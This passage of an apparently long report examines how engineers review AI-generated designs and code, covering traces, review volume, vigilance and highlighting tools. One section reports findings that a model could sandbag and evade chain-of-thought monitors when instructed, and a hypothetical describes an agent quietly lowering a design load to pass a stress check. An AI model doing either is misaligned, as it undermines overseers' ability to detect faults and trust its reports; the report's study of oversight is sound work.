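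Telling people about failure patterns in advance has had mixed results. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), it made them better at anticipating a language model's failures on exam questions in 10 subjects, but worse in 4 others. One difficulty was deciding whether a new question fitted the description of a known failure. An engineer would have the same difficulty with "fails on unusual loading", whereas "assumes a static load unless told otherwise" gives her something definite to check.

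Knowing how a system works is different from understanding its reasoning, and it may not help a reviewer. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI assistant. One group watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other watched a longer video that also explained how it generated suggestions. The experimenters had put a spelling or grammar error into two of every five suggestions. The group that saw the explanation understood the assistant better, but accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters and left more errors in them.

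Rismani and colleagues think these participants may have trusted the assistant too much because they felt they understood it. That is possible, but 48 people is a small sample, and the opposite happened in a pilot with eight people, where the group given the explanation accepted half as large a share of faulty suggestions as the group without it. The safer conclusion is that an explanation of how language models work does not replace a list of this model's mistakes.

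Even people who suspect an error may not act on it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with AI systems, and only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI responses. People who were highly confident in their own answer kept it 38.1% of the time. Deferring was usually sensible, because people working alone got just over a third of the answers right, while teams of people and AI got 81.7%. An experienced structural engineer has much better grounds for overruling an agent than these participants had. The paper recommends showing people, as they work, where the AI has succeeded and failed in each subject. This would also suit a design team that has a shared record of faults.

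### When the model changes

What reviewers know about a system's faults can harm their work after an update. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used the same game but replaced Marvin halfway through the 150 rounds with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. For some workers, the new Marvin made only the kinds of mistakes the old one had made. For others, it also failed on objects that the old one had judged correctly, and these workers did worse than if Marvin had never changed. They kept trusting it where it had been reliable, and had to learn its faults again.

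Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose an agent produced sound designs for 80 of 100 past projects, and its successor does so for 85. If those 85 include only 70 of the original 80, the score is 70/80, or 0.875. The successor is better overall, but it fails on ten projects where reviewers had learned to expect good work.

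The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 on three prediction tasks, including predicting deaths in hospital. Bansal and colleagues trained the old versions on 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000, so an ordinary update might score higher. Nobody seems to have measured such scores for agents that design mechanical parts.

A company could rerun its agent on a set of old projects whenever the agent changes and tell reviewers about any new failures. This takes little work if automatic checks can score the designs. If engineers have to judge each one, the company will probably do it only for major updates.

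### What a reasoning trace reveals

A reasoning trace is the record of an agent's stated plan, intermediate reasoning and tool calls, such as running a simulation. It seems to offer what the human author used to supply, but it can be very long. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use an agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. The engineers paid close attention to the agent's plan, but while it was working, two looked around the room and another declined to read the output with the remark that became the paper's title.

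Once the spreadsheet looked right, the participants left the code alone. Afterwards, none could say how many functions it contained, and only two could explain what the first one did. Catalan and colleagues take this as a sign of shallow engagement. But an engineer can judge a script without counting its functions, and for a small script, checking the spreadsheet is a reasonable use of limited attention. The study is better evidence that people won't voluntarily read long traces than that they should read them.

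A reasoning trace can also leave out something that influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which language models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a reader can't assume that a longer trace is more complete.

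Newer models aren't necessarily easier to follow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour was harder to detect from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working out an answer. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes get past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

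OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" in the model card, which The Stack quotes. But it adds that the findings come largely from tests in which the model had instructions to evade the monitors, and that in other tests Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

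According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. Reports on Astra's design added to the concern because they described it as a looped transformer, a model that passes its data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work without writing anything down. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they mainly feared other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

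None of these tests concerned engineering designs. An agent that assumes a load is static isn't trying to deceive anyone, so measures of how well agents hide sabotage can't be used to estimate how often that assumption will appear in its trace. The point about easy tasks may still apply. An agent has to write out a long calculation to get it right, so the reviewer can follow it. But it can treat a load as static in a single step without writing anything, and the reviewer needs to see that decision most.

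For this reason, the tool calls may be more useful to her than the stated reasoning. If the software around the model logs every simulation with its inputs, the log will show that the agent simulated one constant load of 2 kN and ran no fatigue analysis, even if the agent's explanation is wrong. A reviewer could read the log in a few minutes if the tool separates it from the rest of the trace.

### When she needs the reasons

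The case for judging a design on its own terms begins with the plate's strength, which depends on its shape, material and load. The plate will hold a static 2 kN whether it came from an expert, an agent or a lucky guess. Human authors also misremember why they made a choice, yet companies have long built sound products from their drawings. Reading an agent's reasons takes up working memory that the reviewer could use to assess the design, and a fluent explanation might persuade her to accept a bad design.

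The argument for asking about an agent's reasons is that written requirements are rarely complete. Whoever specified the plate may have known that the load was cyclic and thought it too obvious to mention. A colleague who had stood next to the machine would have known it too, but an agent has only what someone gave it and what it assumes. Incomplete requirements are also why formal proofs can't fully replace engineers' judgement of unfamiliar circuits.

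Reasons also matter after approval. If the machine's load doubles in three years, the next engineer will want to know whether the plate is 20 mm thick because of the stress, the stiffness or the plate sizes in stock. If the reason wasn't recorded, she has to work it out again or leave the thickness alone.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because "reason" can mean two things. It can mean the history of how the agent produced the design, which is the subject of the experiments on reasoning traces. It can also mean a justification, such as "20 mm is enough because the load is static and the stress is 150 MPa". The reviewer can check every part of that justification against the machine and the arithmetic. If the load isn't static, the justification fails, whether or not it describes what went on inside the model.

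So for most designs, the reviewer needs to know what the agent assumed and where each assumption came from, but doesn't need a faithful account of its reasoning. The main weakness of this approach is that the agent can't be relied on to list every assumption. The reviewer can partly make up for this by checking the agent's simulation inputs against the specification, as she would check the numbers in an AI-generated requirements document.

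The history matters when the agent may have tampered with the evidence. Suppose its first plate failed the stress check, and it lowered the load from 3 kN to 2 kN to make the plate pass. The final calculation would look perfect, and the agent could justify 2 kN with a plausible sentence. A reviewer with the original specification would catch the change if the specification gave the load. Otherwise, only the record of earlier runs would reveal the change. Companies should therefore keep the full trace even if nobody reads it routinely.

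### The engineer who signs

Professional rules require more than checking a finished drawing. In the United States, the code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) forbids engineers to sign plans in fields where they lack competence, or plans not prepared under their direction and control. Licensing rules use a similar concept called "responsible charge". The model law of NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work.

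The NSPE's position statement on responsible charge also says that reviewing documents after they are prepared, without involvement in the design process, does not meet the standard. An engineer who received the finished plate design from an agent, confirmed the 150 MPa figure and signed would not meet it, even if the plate were sound. She would be in a much better position if she had set the load cases herself and approved the main decisions as the agent worked.

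The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied these principles to AI in Case 24-02. An engineer had used AI-assisted drafting software to produce plans for groundwater infrastructure and given them only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the software itself.

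These rules require an engineer to understand the engineering decisions in a design well enough to take responsibility for them. For the plate, that includes knowing whether the load is cyclic, and it would not be a defence that the agent had assumed it was static. She doesn't need to understand how a language model works, just as she can sign a design based on a stress simulation without having read the simulation's source code.

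The duty is strongest for buildings, bridges and other public works, where the law often requires a licensed engineer's signature. Most US states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer, and software and chip designs rarely need a signature at all. In those fields, the employer has to decide how much a reviewer must understand before approving an agent's design.

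## How volume and long sessions change the reviewer's effort

AI agents can produce designs faster than anyone can read them. A team's total review effort is the number of designs multiplied by the average effort on each. If AI tools raise the number of designs by 23% and reviewers put as much effort into each one as before, total effort also rises by 23%. If it rises further, reviewers are putting more effort into each design. The designs may be larger or contain more faults, which would be an artefact effect, or reviewers may trust them less, which would be a label effect.

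Effort per design can also fall as volume rises, because reviewers with a fixed number of hours may spend less time on each one. Their total effort stays the same, so the drop doesn't appear on their timesheets. Nearly all the evidence on volume comes from software, where the tools record every review.

### More pull requests at 700 companies

The 23% comes from a 2026 paper by Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. They analysed records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the data covered 300 million work events from more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies, from 2021 to March 2026.

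TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* explains that Chen and Stratton identified when each company started using AI agents. They compared the change at that company with the change over the same period at companies that adopted agents at other times. This removes the effect of trends common to every company, but not the effect of a company's own reasons for adopting agents in a particular month, such as a new product that would have meant more code anyway. By the end of the period, 95% of the companies had adopted agents, so few remained for comparison.

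After adoption, companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. Comments per pull request rose by 35%, and the share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. (The summary at the top of that article gives 49% for comments, but its main text gives 35%, as UA.News does.)

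These are calendar days, so they include the time a pull request waits for a reviewer and the time its author takes to make corrections, as well as the review itself. Suppose review requests arrive at random and keep one engineer busy 60% of the time. In the simplest queueing model, the average request takes 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as long as the review itself, because it has to wait for the requests ahead of it. With 23% more requests, she is busy 73.8% of the time and the factor is 1/(1 − 0.738) = 3.8. The average elapsed time rises by 53%, although she spends the same amount of time on each design.

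The result depends heavily on how busy the reviewer already was. If the company also has 14% more reviewers, elapsed time rises by about 13% for a reviewer who was busy 60% of the time, and by about 81% for one who was busy 85% of the time. A 49% rise in elapsed time could therefore occur with more effort per design, the same effort or less.

Comments are a more direct sign of effort. With 23% more pull requests and 35% more comments on each, total comments rose by about 66%. But UA.News also reports that AI agents wrote 23.3% of the review comments. If the 35% includes those comments, and agents wrote almost none before, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.04), and nearly all the extra human effort came from the larger number of pull requests.

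Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests a human reviewer sent back for corrections nearly doubled. This is the best sign of extra work per design, because each returned request needs at least one more review. The cause is unclear from this figure, since either faultier code or stricter reviewers would produce the same increase.

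When Jellyfish announced an early version of the paper, based on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, it said that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. Quality could hold steady despite more corrections if reviewers are catching the extra faults, but that would take them more effort. Jellyfish has a commercial interest in the subject because its customers want to know whether AI tools are worthwhile.

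Chen and Stratton found no significant change in how many features companies completed. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap between writing code and releasing software, and attributed it to human bottlenecks. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, pull requests rose by 65% but releases by only 20% among developers whose AI agents edited code alongside them. Review may account for only part of the gap, because testing, security checks and deployment also come between a pull request and a release.

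Pull request counts also don't show changes in size. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) quotes 2025 data on over 10,000 developers from Faros AI, another seller of engineering analytics. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, which were 154% larger on average, and review time rose by 91%. If that is time per pull request, the time per line fell by about a quarter (1.91/2.54 = 0.75), so a review could take longer and still be less thorough. But these teams may differ from others in many ways, and their review time may again be mostly time spent waiting.

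### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company where volume grew much more. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

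| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human reviewer's comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

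The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the number of developers grew too. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

Across the company, the number of pull requests with a human reviewer's comment grew by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21/39 = 1.67), close to the growth in reviewers and far below the growth in total pull requests. Each reviewer seems to have had the capacity for a few detailed reviews a month and reviewed the rest less thoroughly.

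There are other possible explanations for why fewer pull requests received a reviewer's comment after the mandate. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without writing anything, and may have less to write when an AI reviewer has already raised the obvious points. The average number of human comments per pull request rose after the mandate, perhaps because people had longer discussions about fewer changes or were replying to the AI reviewers.

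The data showed no sharp drop in quality. The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same repository. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%.

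He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. But the results are weak evidence that review still worked as well as before, because a team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, and may fix the problem with a new change instead. The trends in human review come from a single company with no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of volume from the effect of a decision to rely on AI reviewers.

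Reviewers seem to have responded to AI in opposite ways in the two data sets. At the companies Chen and Stratton studied, people sent back more pull requests, while at the company He and colleagues studied, they left more reviews to machines. The size of the increase may explain the difference. A company can absorb 23% more pull requests by asking more people to review, but it can't easily find three times as many reviewing hours.

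### Records from open projects

Human review has also become less common in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked pull requests at 224 organisations from early 2024. Someone other than the author reviewed a smaller share of AI pull requests than of the rest, typically by 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may have caused it.

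Human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, and the rate for non-AI pull requests fell nearly to the rate for AI ones. A workflow effect would produce this pattern, since reviewers short of time will probably cut back on everything. A label effect or an artefact effect should mainly change how reviewers treat AI-generated code. However, only 17% of pull requests carried traceable signs of AI by the end, and the "non-AI" group probably included some that AI had helped to write.

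Estimates of how much agent-written work humans review depend partly on what counts as a review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects, and AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, so the share that nobody read is lower than 61%.

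By contrast, a separate analysis of public projects in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written pull requests. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

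A developer who instructed the agent already knows what the design is for, so checking it takes her less mental effort, but she is also likely to share any mistaken assumption that came from her instructions.

### What reviewers report

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that the size and number of AI-driven pull requests strained their attention and could lead to shallow or missed reviews. One complained that managers assume AI can finish a task in 40 minutes, while reviewing the code is "not factored into anything". However, the surveyed developers did not report a significant change in the preventable quality problems that authors left in their pull requests, so volume seems to have been a bigger problem for them than worse code.

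*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience from 31 countries. (*Plausible Is Not Enough* also had 239 respondents, so the two papers may draw on the same survey.) Respondents did not reject AI-authored pull requests on principle, but before putting effort into one, they wanted it to have a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project and evidence beyond the routine automated tests. They also wanted someone to answer questions and take responsibility after the merge.

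Rahman and colleagues call the lack of rationale, testing evidence and ownership "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to make up for it. Even a correct change can have a lot of this debt. If a sound bracket drawing doesn't state the load on the bracket, the reviewer has to find it before she can confirm the design. Much of this work is extraneous cognitive load, since the author could have removed it by adding one line. The survey shows what reviewers say they would do in such cases, but not how long the extra work takes.

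Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. This is some evidence that reviewers put more effort into each AI-generated design, but an extra round with an agent that replies in seconds may take less work than one with a busy colleague.

IT Brew reports that 85% of 1,528 professionals surveyed by GitLab believed AI had "shifted the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it". That can be true even if no individual review has become harder, because review becomes the bottleneck once writing is fast enough. GitLab sells a platform for testing, securing and releasing software, so it has an interest in drawing attention to those stages.

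In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Garousi (2026) separates two burdens that such surveys mix. The oversight burden is the work of reviewing, repairing and integrating what AI produces. Cognitive overload is the strain of filtering and comparing its suggestions. An engineer who asks for code to validate data might receive three versions with optional settings and helper functions. Even if all three are correct, she has to work out which one fits the rest of the system. Mechanical engineers face the same problem when a tool offers sixteen drone designs instead of two.

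Garousi argues that AI speeds up production while people's capacity to check it stays limited, so beyond some point, reviewing another piece of output takes more effort than AI saved in producing it. The logic is sound, but the article doesn't establish where that point is. It draws on eight sources, seven of them written by practitioners, and only two of the eight discuss overload. Its graph of burden against productivity is an illustration and isn't based on measurements.

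Reviewers may also have more other work to do. According to Scientific American, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that employees at one US technology company took on more tasks and worked faster with AI. The hours that AI saves in writing do not necessarily go to review.

### Attention over a session

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement, and they have since found it in many monitoring tasks.

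A decline in detection over a long session can come from a higher criterion (the observer needs more evidence before reporting a problem), a lower sensitivity (the observer is less able to distinguish problems from non-problems), or both. Raja Parasuraman's experiments in the 1970s found that sensitivity falls mainly when events arrive quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A reviewer working through a long queue, comparing each change with requirements she remembers, is in a similar position.

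The comparison is limited because a reviewer can set her own pace, reread a passage and take a break, while Mackworth's pointer moved whether or not anyone was looking. Tiredness may therefore lead her to leave pages unread more than to miss faults on the pages she reads. Gonçalves and colleagues observed that some reviewers stopped when they ran out of time or energy.

If AI systems make fewer mistakes, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. In visual search experiments, Jeremy Wolfe and others have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The total number of faults that get through could still fall.

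Automation adds a reason to check less. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, people with an automated aid missed many of the events it failed to report. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links complacency to situations where several tasks compete for a person's attention. An engineer with one AI-checked design on her desk may go through it herself, but with fifteen waiting, she has a strong reason to assume that anything the AI reviewer didn't flag is fine. At He and colleagues' company, 84% of pull requests had an AI review, but the study doesn't show whether people missed more of the faults that the AI reviewer had missed.

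Attention can also fall within a single task. The four engineers whom Catalan and colleagues watched paid much less attention to the coding agent's work than to its plan. This differs from a vigilance decrement because the task was short and attention fell just as the agent began to fill the screen with text. Catalan and colleagues attribute the drop to the amount of text, which they regard as extraneous load.

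The paper describes the engineers' approach as "greedy" because they began with the easiest check that could confirm success and looked deeper only if it failed. This can work well. The engineer who refused to read the agent's output still noticed inconsistencies in the result, and he gave the agent clearer instructions until it got the result right. But the approach fails when a wrong design passes the easiest check, as when the pump function that discarded zero readings passed its test.

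Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026), in *An Eye for AI*, tracked the eyes of 35 professional and student developers while an AI tool suggested code. The developers never looked at about half of the suggestions. They spent about 0.9 seconds on each one they did look at, and rejected over 75% of those. At these rates, a developer shown 100 suggestions would look at them for about 45 seconds in total and use at most 12 or 13.

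A suggestion enters the program only if the developer accepts it, so these figures don't mean that half of the AI-generated code went in unread. Ignoring a suggestion is often a sensible way to limit cognitive load. Alakmeh and colleagues are more concerned about the interruptions. Looking at the suggestions takes less than a minute, but each one can break the developer's train of thought, and the 0.9 seconds doesn't include the time needed to recover it. When a reviewer approves a finished pull request, however, anything she skipped becomes part of the product.

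Neither study followed people through a day of reviewing. Together with the older experiments, they make it likely that reviewers miss more faults as a long session goes on, but nobody seems to have measured how quickly this happens when engineers review AI-generated designs.

### Less effort on each design, more faults passed

In an invented example, an engineer has four hours a day to review designs like the pump bracket, each with one fault. She catches 70% of faults when she spends 30 minutes on a design and 45% when she spends 15. Then the number of designs doubles.

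| Case | Designs per day | Minutes on each | Total hours | Faults caught | Faults passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 8 | 30 | 4 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Twice the designs, same time on each | 16 | 30 | 8 | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| Twice the designs, same total time | 16 | 15 | 4 | 7.2 | 8.8 |

If she keeps to four hours, the time per design halves and 6.4 more faults get through each day. Of these, 2.4 come from the larger number of designs and 4.0 from the shorter reviews. The designs are no harder to review and no more likely to be faulty than before. If AI-generated designs also contained more faults, as several studies of code have found for some kinds of fault, even more would get through.

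Most measures a company is likely to have would look good. Review time per design has halved, so a manager might conclude that AI-generated designs are easier to review. Faults caught have risen from 5.6 to 7.2 a day, so the reviewer seems more productive. A workload questionnaire after each design might even show less mental demand, because skimming is easier than reading, though its time pressure rating should rise.

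Volume can affect both sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). A reviewer who reads half as much has less evidence for telling a sound design from a faulty one, so d′ falls. Flagging a fault takes time, since she has to explain it, answer the author and look at the corrected version. With a long queue, she may let pass a doubtful point that she would have raised on a quiet day, which is an increase in c. The growing number of silent approvals at He and colleagues' company could reflect either effect, or neither if the changes under review were sound.

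In the example, faults passed per design rise from 0.30 to 0.55, so the share of changes that a team later reverts should rise too. He and colleagues found that it fell slightly at their company. The AI reviewers may have caught faults that people no longer looked for, or some faults may not have surfaced yet. Reviewers may also have approved the easy changes quickly and saved their time for the risky ones, whereas the engineer in the example spreads her time evenly. Only a workflow experiment with known faults could distinguish these explanations.

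A mechanical engineering team would probably struggle with a smaller increase in volume, because it has fewer automated checks to take over the work. The problem would also take longer to show up in its records, because a bracket approved during a week of sixteen drawings a day might not crack until it has been vibrating for nine months.

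## Whether explanations, highlights and AI assistants lower the load

A reviewer with a long queue might use a tool to make each design easier to check. An assistant can explain the code, highlights can mark the parts most likely to be wrong, and an AI reviewer can list faults before she starts. But each also gives her something else to read and judge, so her total load could go up or down. The experiments so far used code, and several studied people writing it rather than reviewing it.

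### An assistant beside the code

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, gave 20 computer science students six Java programs of about 30, 45 or 70 lines. For half of the programs, the students could ask Google's Gemini anything on a second screen. An explanation should lower the load because a reader who knows what a block of lines does can treat it as one element. But she also has to write questions, read the answers and decide whether to believe them.

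After a few minutes of reading, the students lost access to Gemini and answered four multiple-choice questions with the code still on the screen. During both stages, a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every 3 to 5 seconds, and the students pressed a button in response. Slower presses indicated a higher load.

Students reacted 11.2% more slowly in the tasks with Gemini. The slowdown was 12.7% during reading and 6.9% during the quiz, when nobody had Gemini. Their NASA-TLX workload ratings didn't differ significantly, and neither did their answers to a separate question about difficulty. Quiz scores averaged 3.22 out of 4 after reading with Gemini and 3.23 after reading without it.

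White and colleagues removed the periods when anyone was typing, so typing doesn't explain the students' slower reactions. With those periods included, the slowdown would have been 13.5%. Looking back and forth between two screens probably accounts for some of the slowdown, so an assistant built into the code editor might slow reactions less. The statistical model included a separate average speed for each student but a single effect of Gemini for all of them, which can make a result from 20 people look more certain than it is.

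White and colleagues suggest that Gemini interrupted students as they built an understanding of the code, so they had to do more of that work during the quiz. This fits what about a quarter of the students said, which was that they let Gemini's explanations replace reading the code. One of them complained of having "missed a lot of vital information". But students might also have reacted more slowly for a while because the reading task had tired them more.

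The study can't show whether the extra load was worthwhile. Students got full marks on about half of the tasks even without help, which left little room for Gemini to improve their scores. The questions tested understanding, and nobody had to find a fault. The slowdown was similar for the shortest and longest programs (8.9% and 9.5%). If the effort of managing an assistant stays fairly constant while its benefit grows with difficulty, an assistant could still be worthwhile on much harder code.

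The participants were novices, and only three had five or more years of Java experience, so the study is weak evidence about professionals. White and colleagues also varied only the reading aid, so their result doesn't show whether AI-generated code is harder to read than human-written code.

### Summaries and rewritten code

A summary should save the reviewer some of the work of collecting context, which is mostly extraneous load. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which several AI agents examine a change's purpose, its risk of bugs, its effects on other modules and how it behaves when run. Another agent combines their findings into a summary, with the evidence next to each claim and any uncertain or contradictory findings marked.

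This is a proposal, and no controlled experiment seems to have tested AI summaries on human reviewers. A summary could fail if reviewers read it instead of the code, as the students did with Gemini's explanations. It could also be too long. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) cites research in which the long-winded output of language models increased cognitive load.

Rewriting the code is a more drastic aid. *GazeCopilot* (Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis, 2025) tested this with 25 developers, who read messy code while an eye tracker recorded signs of difficulty, such as long fixations and wide pupils. The tool sent GitHub Copilot a description of these signs with a request to improve the code. The developers understood the result faster and more accurately than code that Copilot had rewritten from their own instructions. They also understood it more accurately than code rewritten from a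 fixed prompt, which assumed that every sign of difficulty was present.

Elfares and colleagues conclude that the tool works by changing only what the developer found hard. However, their example prompt describes the developer's general state without naming any lines, so it is unclear how Copilot would identify which parts to change.

A more basic problem with a rewritten copy is that the reviewer is approving the original, and the copy may lack one of the original's faults or contain a new one. Elfares and colleagues measured comprehension, perceived readability and the developers' sense of control, so their results don't show whether easier reading helped the developers find faults.

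### Highlighting the uncertain parts

*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that AI-generated changes look equally confident throughout, so reviewers can't tell which parts are riskier and need more attention. Highlights could help, but that depends on what they represent.

A language model writes code in small units called tokens and assigns each one a probability. The simplest tool highlights the least probable ones. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared this with highlighting the tokens that a programmer would probably have to change. They identified those tokens by asking earlier participants to correct the same code and marking each token that at least four out of six had edited.

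Thirty programmers at a large technology company then each corrected three short Python programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model, with up to ten minutes for each program. They corrected one program without highlights and one with each of the two kinds of highlights, which marked about the same amount of code.

| Average result | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
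| Minutes per program | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Self-rated load, out of 100 | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 |
| Usefulness of the highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no benefit. People were significantly faster when the highlights marked likely edits than when they marked low-probability tokens, but the advantage over no highlights was only marginal (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed and self-rated load were not significant. The experiment had 30 participants, and most of them hit the time limit in two of the three conditions, so it could easily have missed a real improvement.

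The low-probability highlights failed because a model can assign low probability to harmless code and high probability to faulty code. If it could reasonably call a variable `total`, `count` or `result`, each name gets a low probability, and the tool highlights a good choice. In the pump function that averaged pressure readings, the faulty `if r` is such common Python that a model would probably assign it a high probability. A reviewer guided by the highlights would then inspect the variable names and skip the fault. The same could happen with security flaws, since *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) warns that models can be highly confident in vulnerable code.

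The better highlights seem to have attracted edits to the marked code without reducing edits elsewhere. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that people left 87.1% of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when there were no highlights. That comparison is misleading because the 79.3% includes the tokens most in need of editing. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that people with no highlights also left unchanged about 87% of the tokens that the better highlights would have left unmarked.

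Results from one program hint at overreliance on highlights, though the numbers are far too small to establish it. The program converted numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero to every answer, and the highlight marked exactly that zero. Deleting it made all the tests pass, but the program still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with this highlight submitted the incomplete fix, compared with two of the eleven who had no highlights. They also submitted it sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average instead of 7.5.

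The highlight was based on edits by people who had also worked with automated tests, so it was bound to miss that case if they had missed it. Any tool that learns from past corrections has this limitation, because it can't point to faults that people usually overlook.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested a best case, because people had already corrected the exact programs used in the experiment. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) tries to mark likely repairs in new code, using examples of faulty code paired with the smallest change that fixes each one. It relies on the Vasconcelos experiment for evidence that programmers would benefit.

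### Highlights that offer a choice

Programmers in that experiment complained that a highlight didn't show them what to do. Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), in *HiLDe*, tested a tool that offers such guidance. At each point in the code, a second language model examines what the first one might have written instead. The tool highlights only the points where an alternative would make a significant difference, and lists the alternatives with a short explanation of each. For example, at a line that scrambles a password for storage, it suggests stronger methods and explains why they are better.

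Eighteen people, sixteen of them students, wrote four short programs with security risks. They used HiLDe for two programs and an ordinary assistant for the other two. With HiLDe, their code had 31% fewer vulnerabilities (2.67 on average instead of 3.89). They spent 76 seconds on each suggestion before accepting it, compared with 36 seconds with the ordinary assistant, and took longer overall (515 seconds per program instead of 396, p = 0.053). Their ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration were nearly the same with both tools.

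This is the clearest improvement from any of the highlighting tools, but some of it may have little to do with attention. The ordinary assistant suggested only a weak way of scrambling passwords, and everyone who used it ended up with an insecure method. HiLDe showed its users better methods. A reviewer of finished code needs to notice that something is wrong, and the experiment didn't test whether highlights alone would help with that.

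People using HiLDe also missed one problem. The program had to open a file only if it was inside a permitted folder. They often chose an alternative that blocked paths leading out of the folder, but none of them blocked symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location. One person using the ordinary assistant did block them, after consulting outside documentation. One person is weak evidence, but a list of alternatives can easily make a programmer feel that she has considered every option.

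According to the paper, participants trusted AI-generated code more after using HiLDe, but the printed average for trust is lower with HiLDe (3.39) than without it (3.72).

### AI review comments

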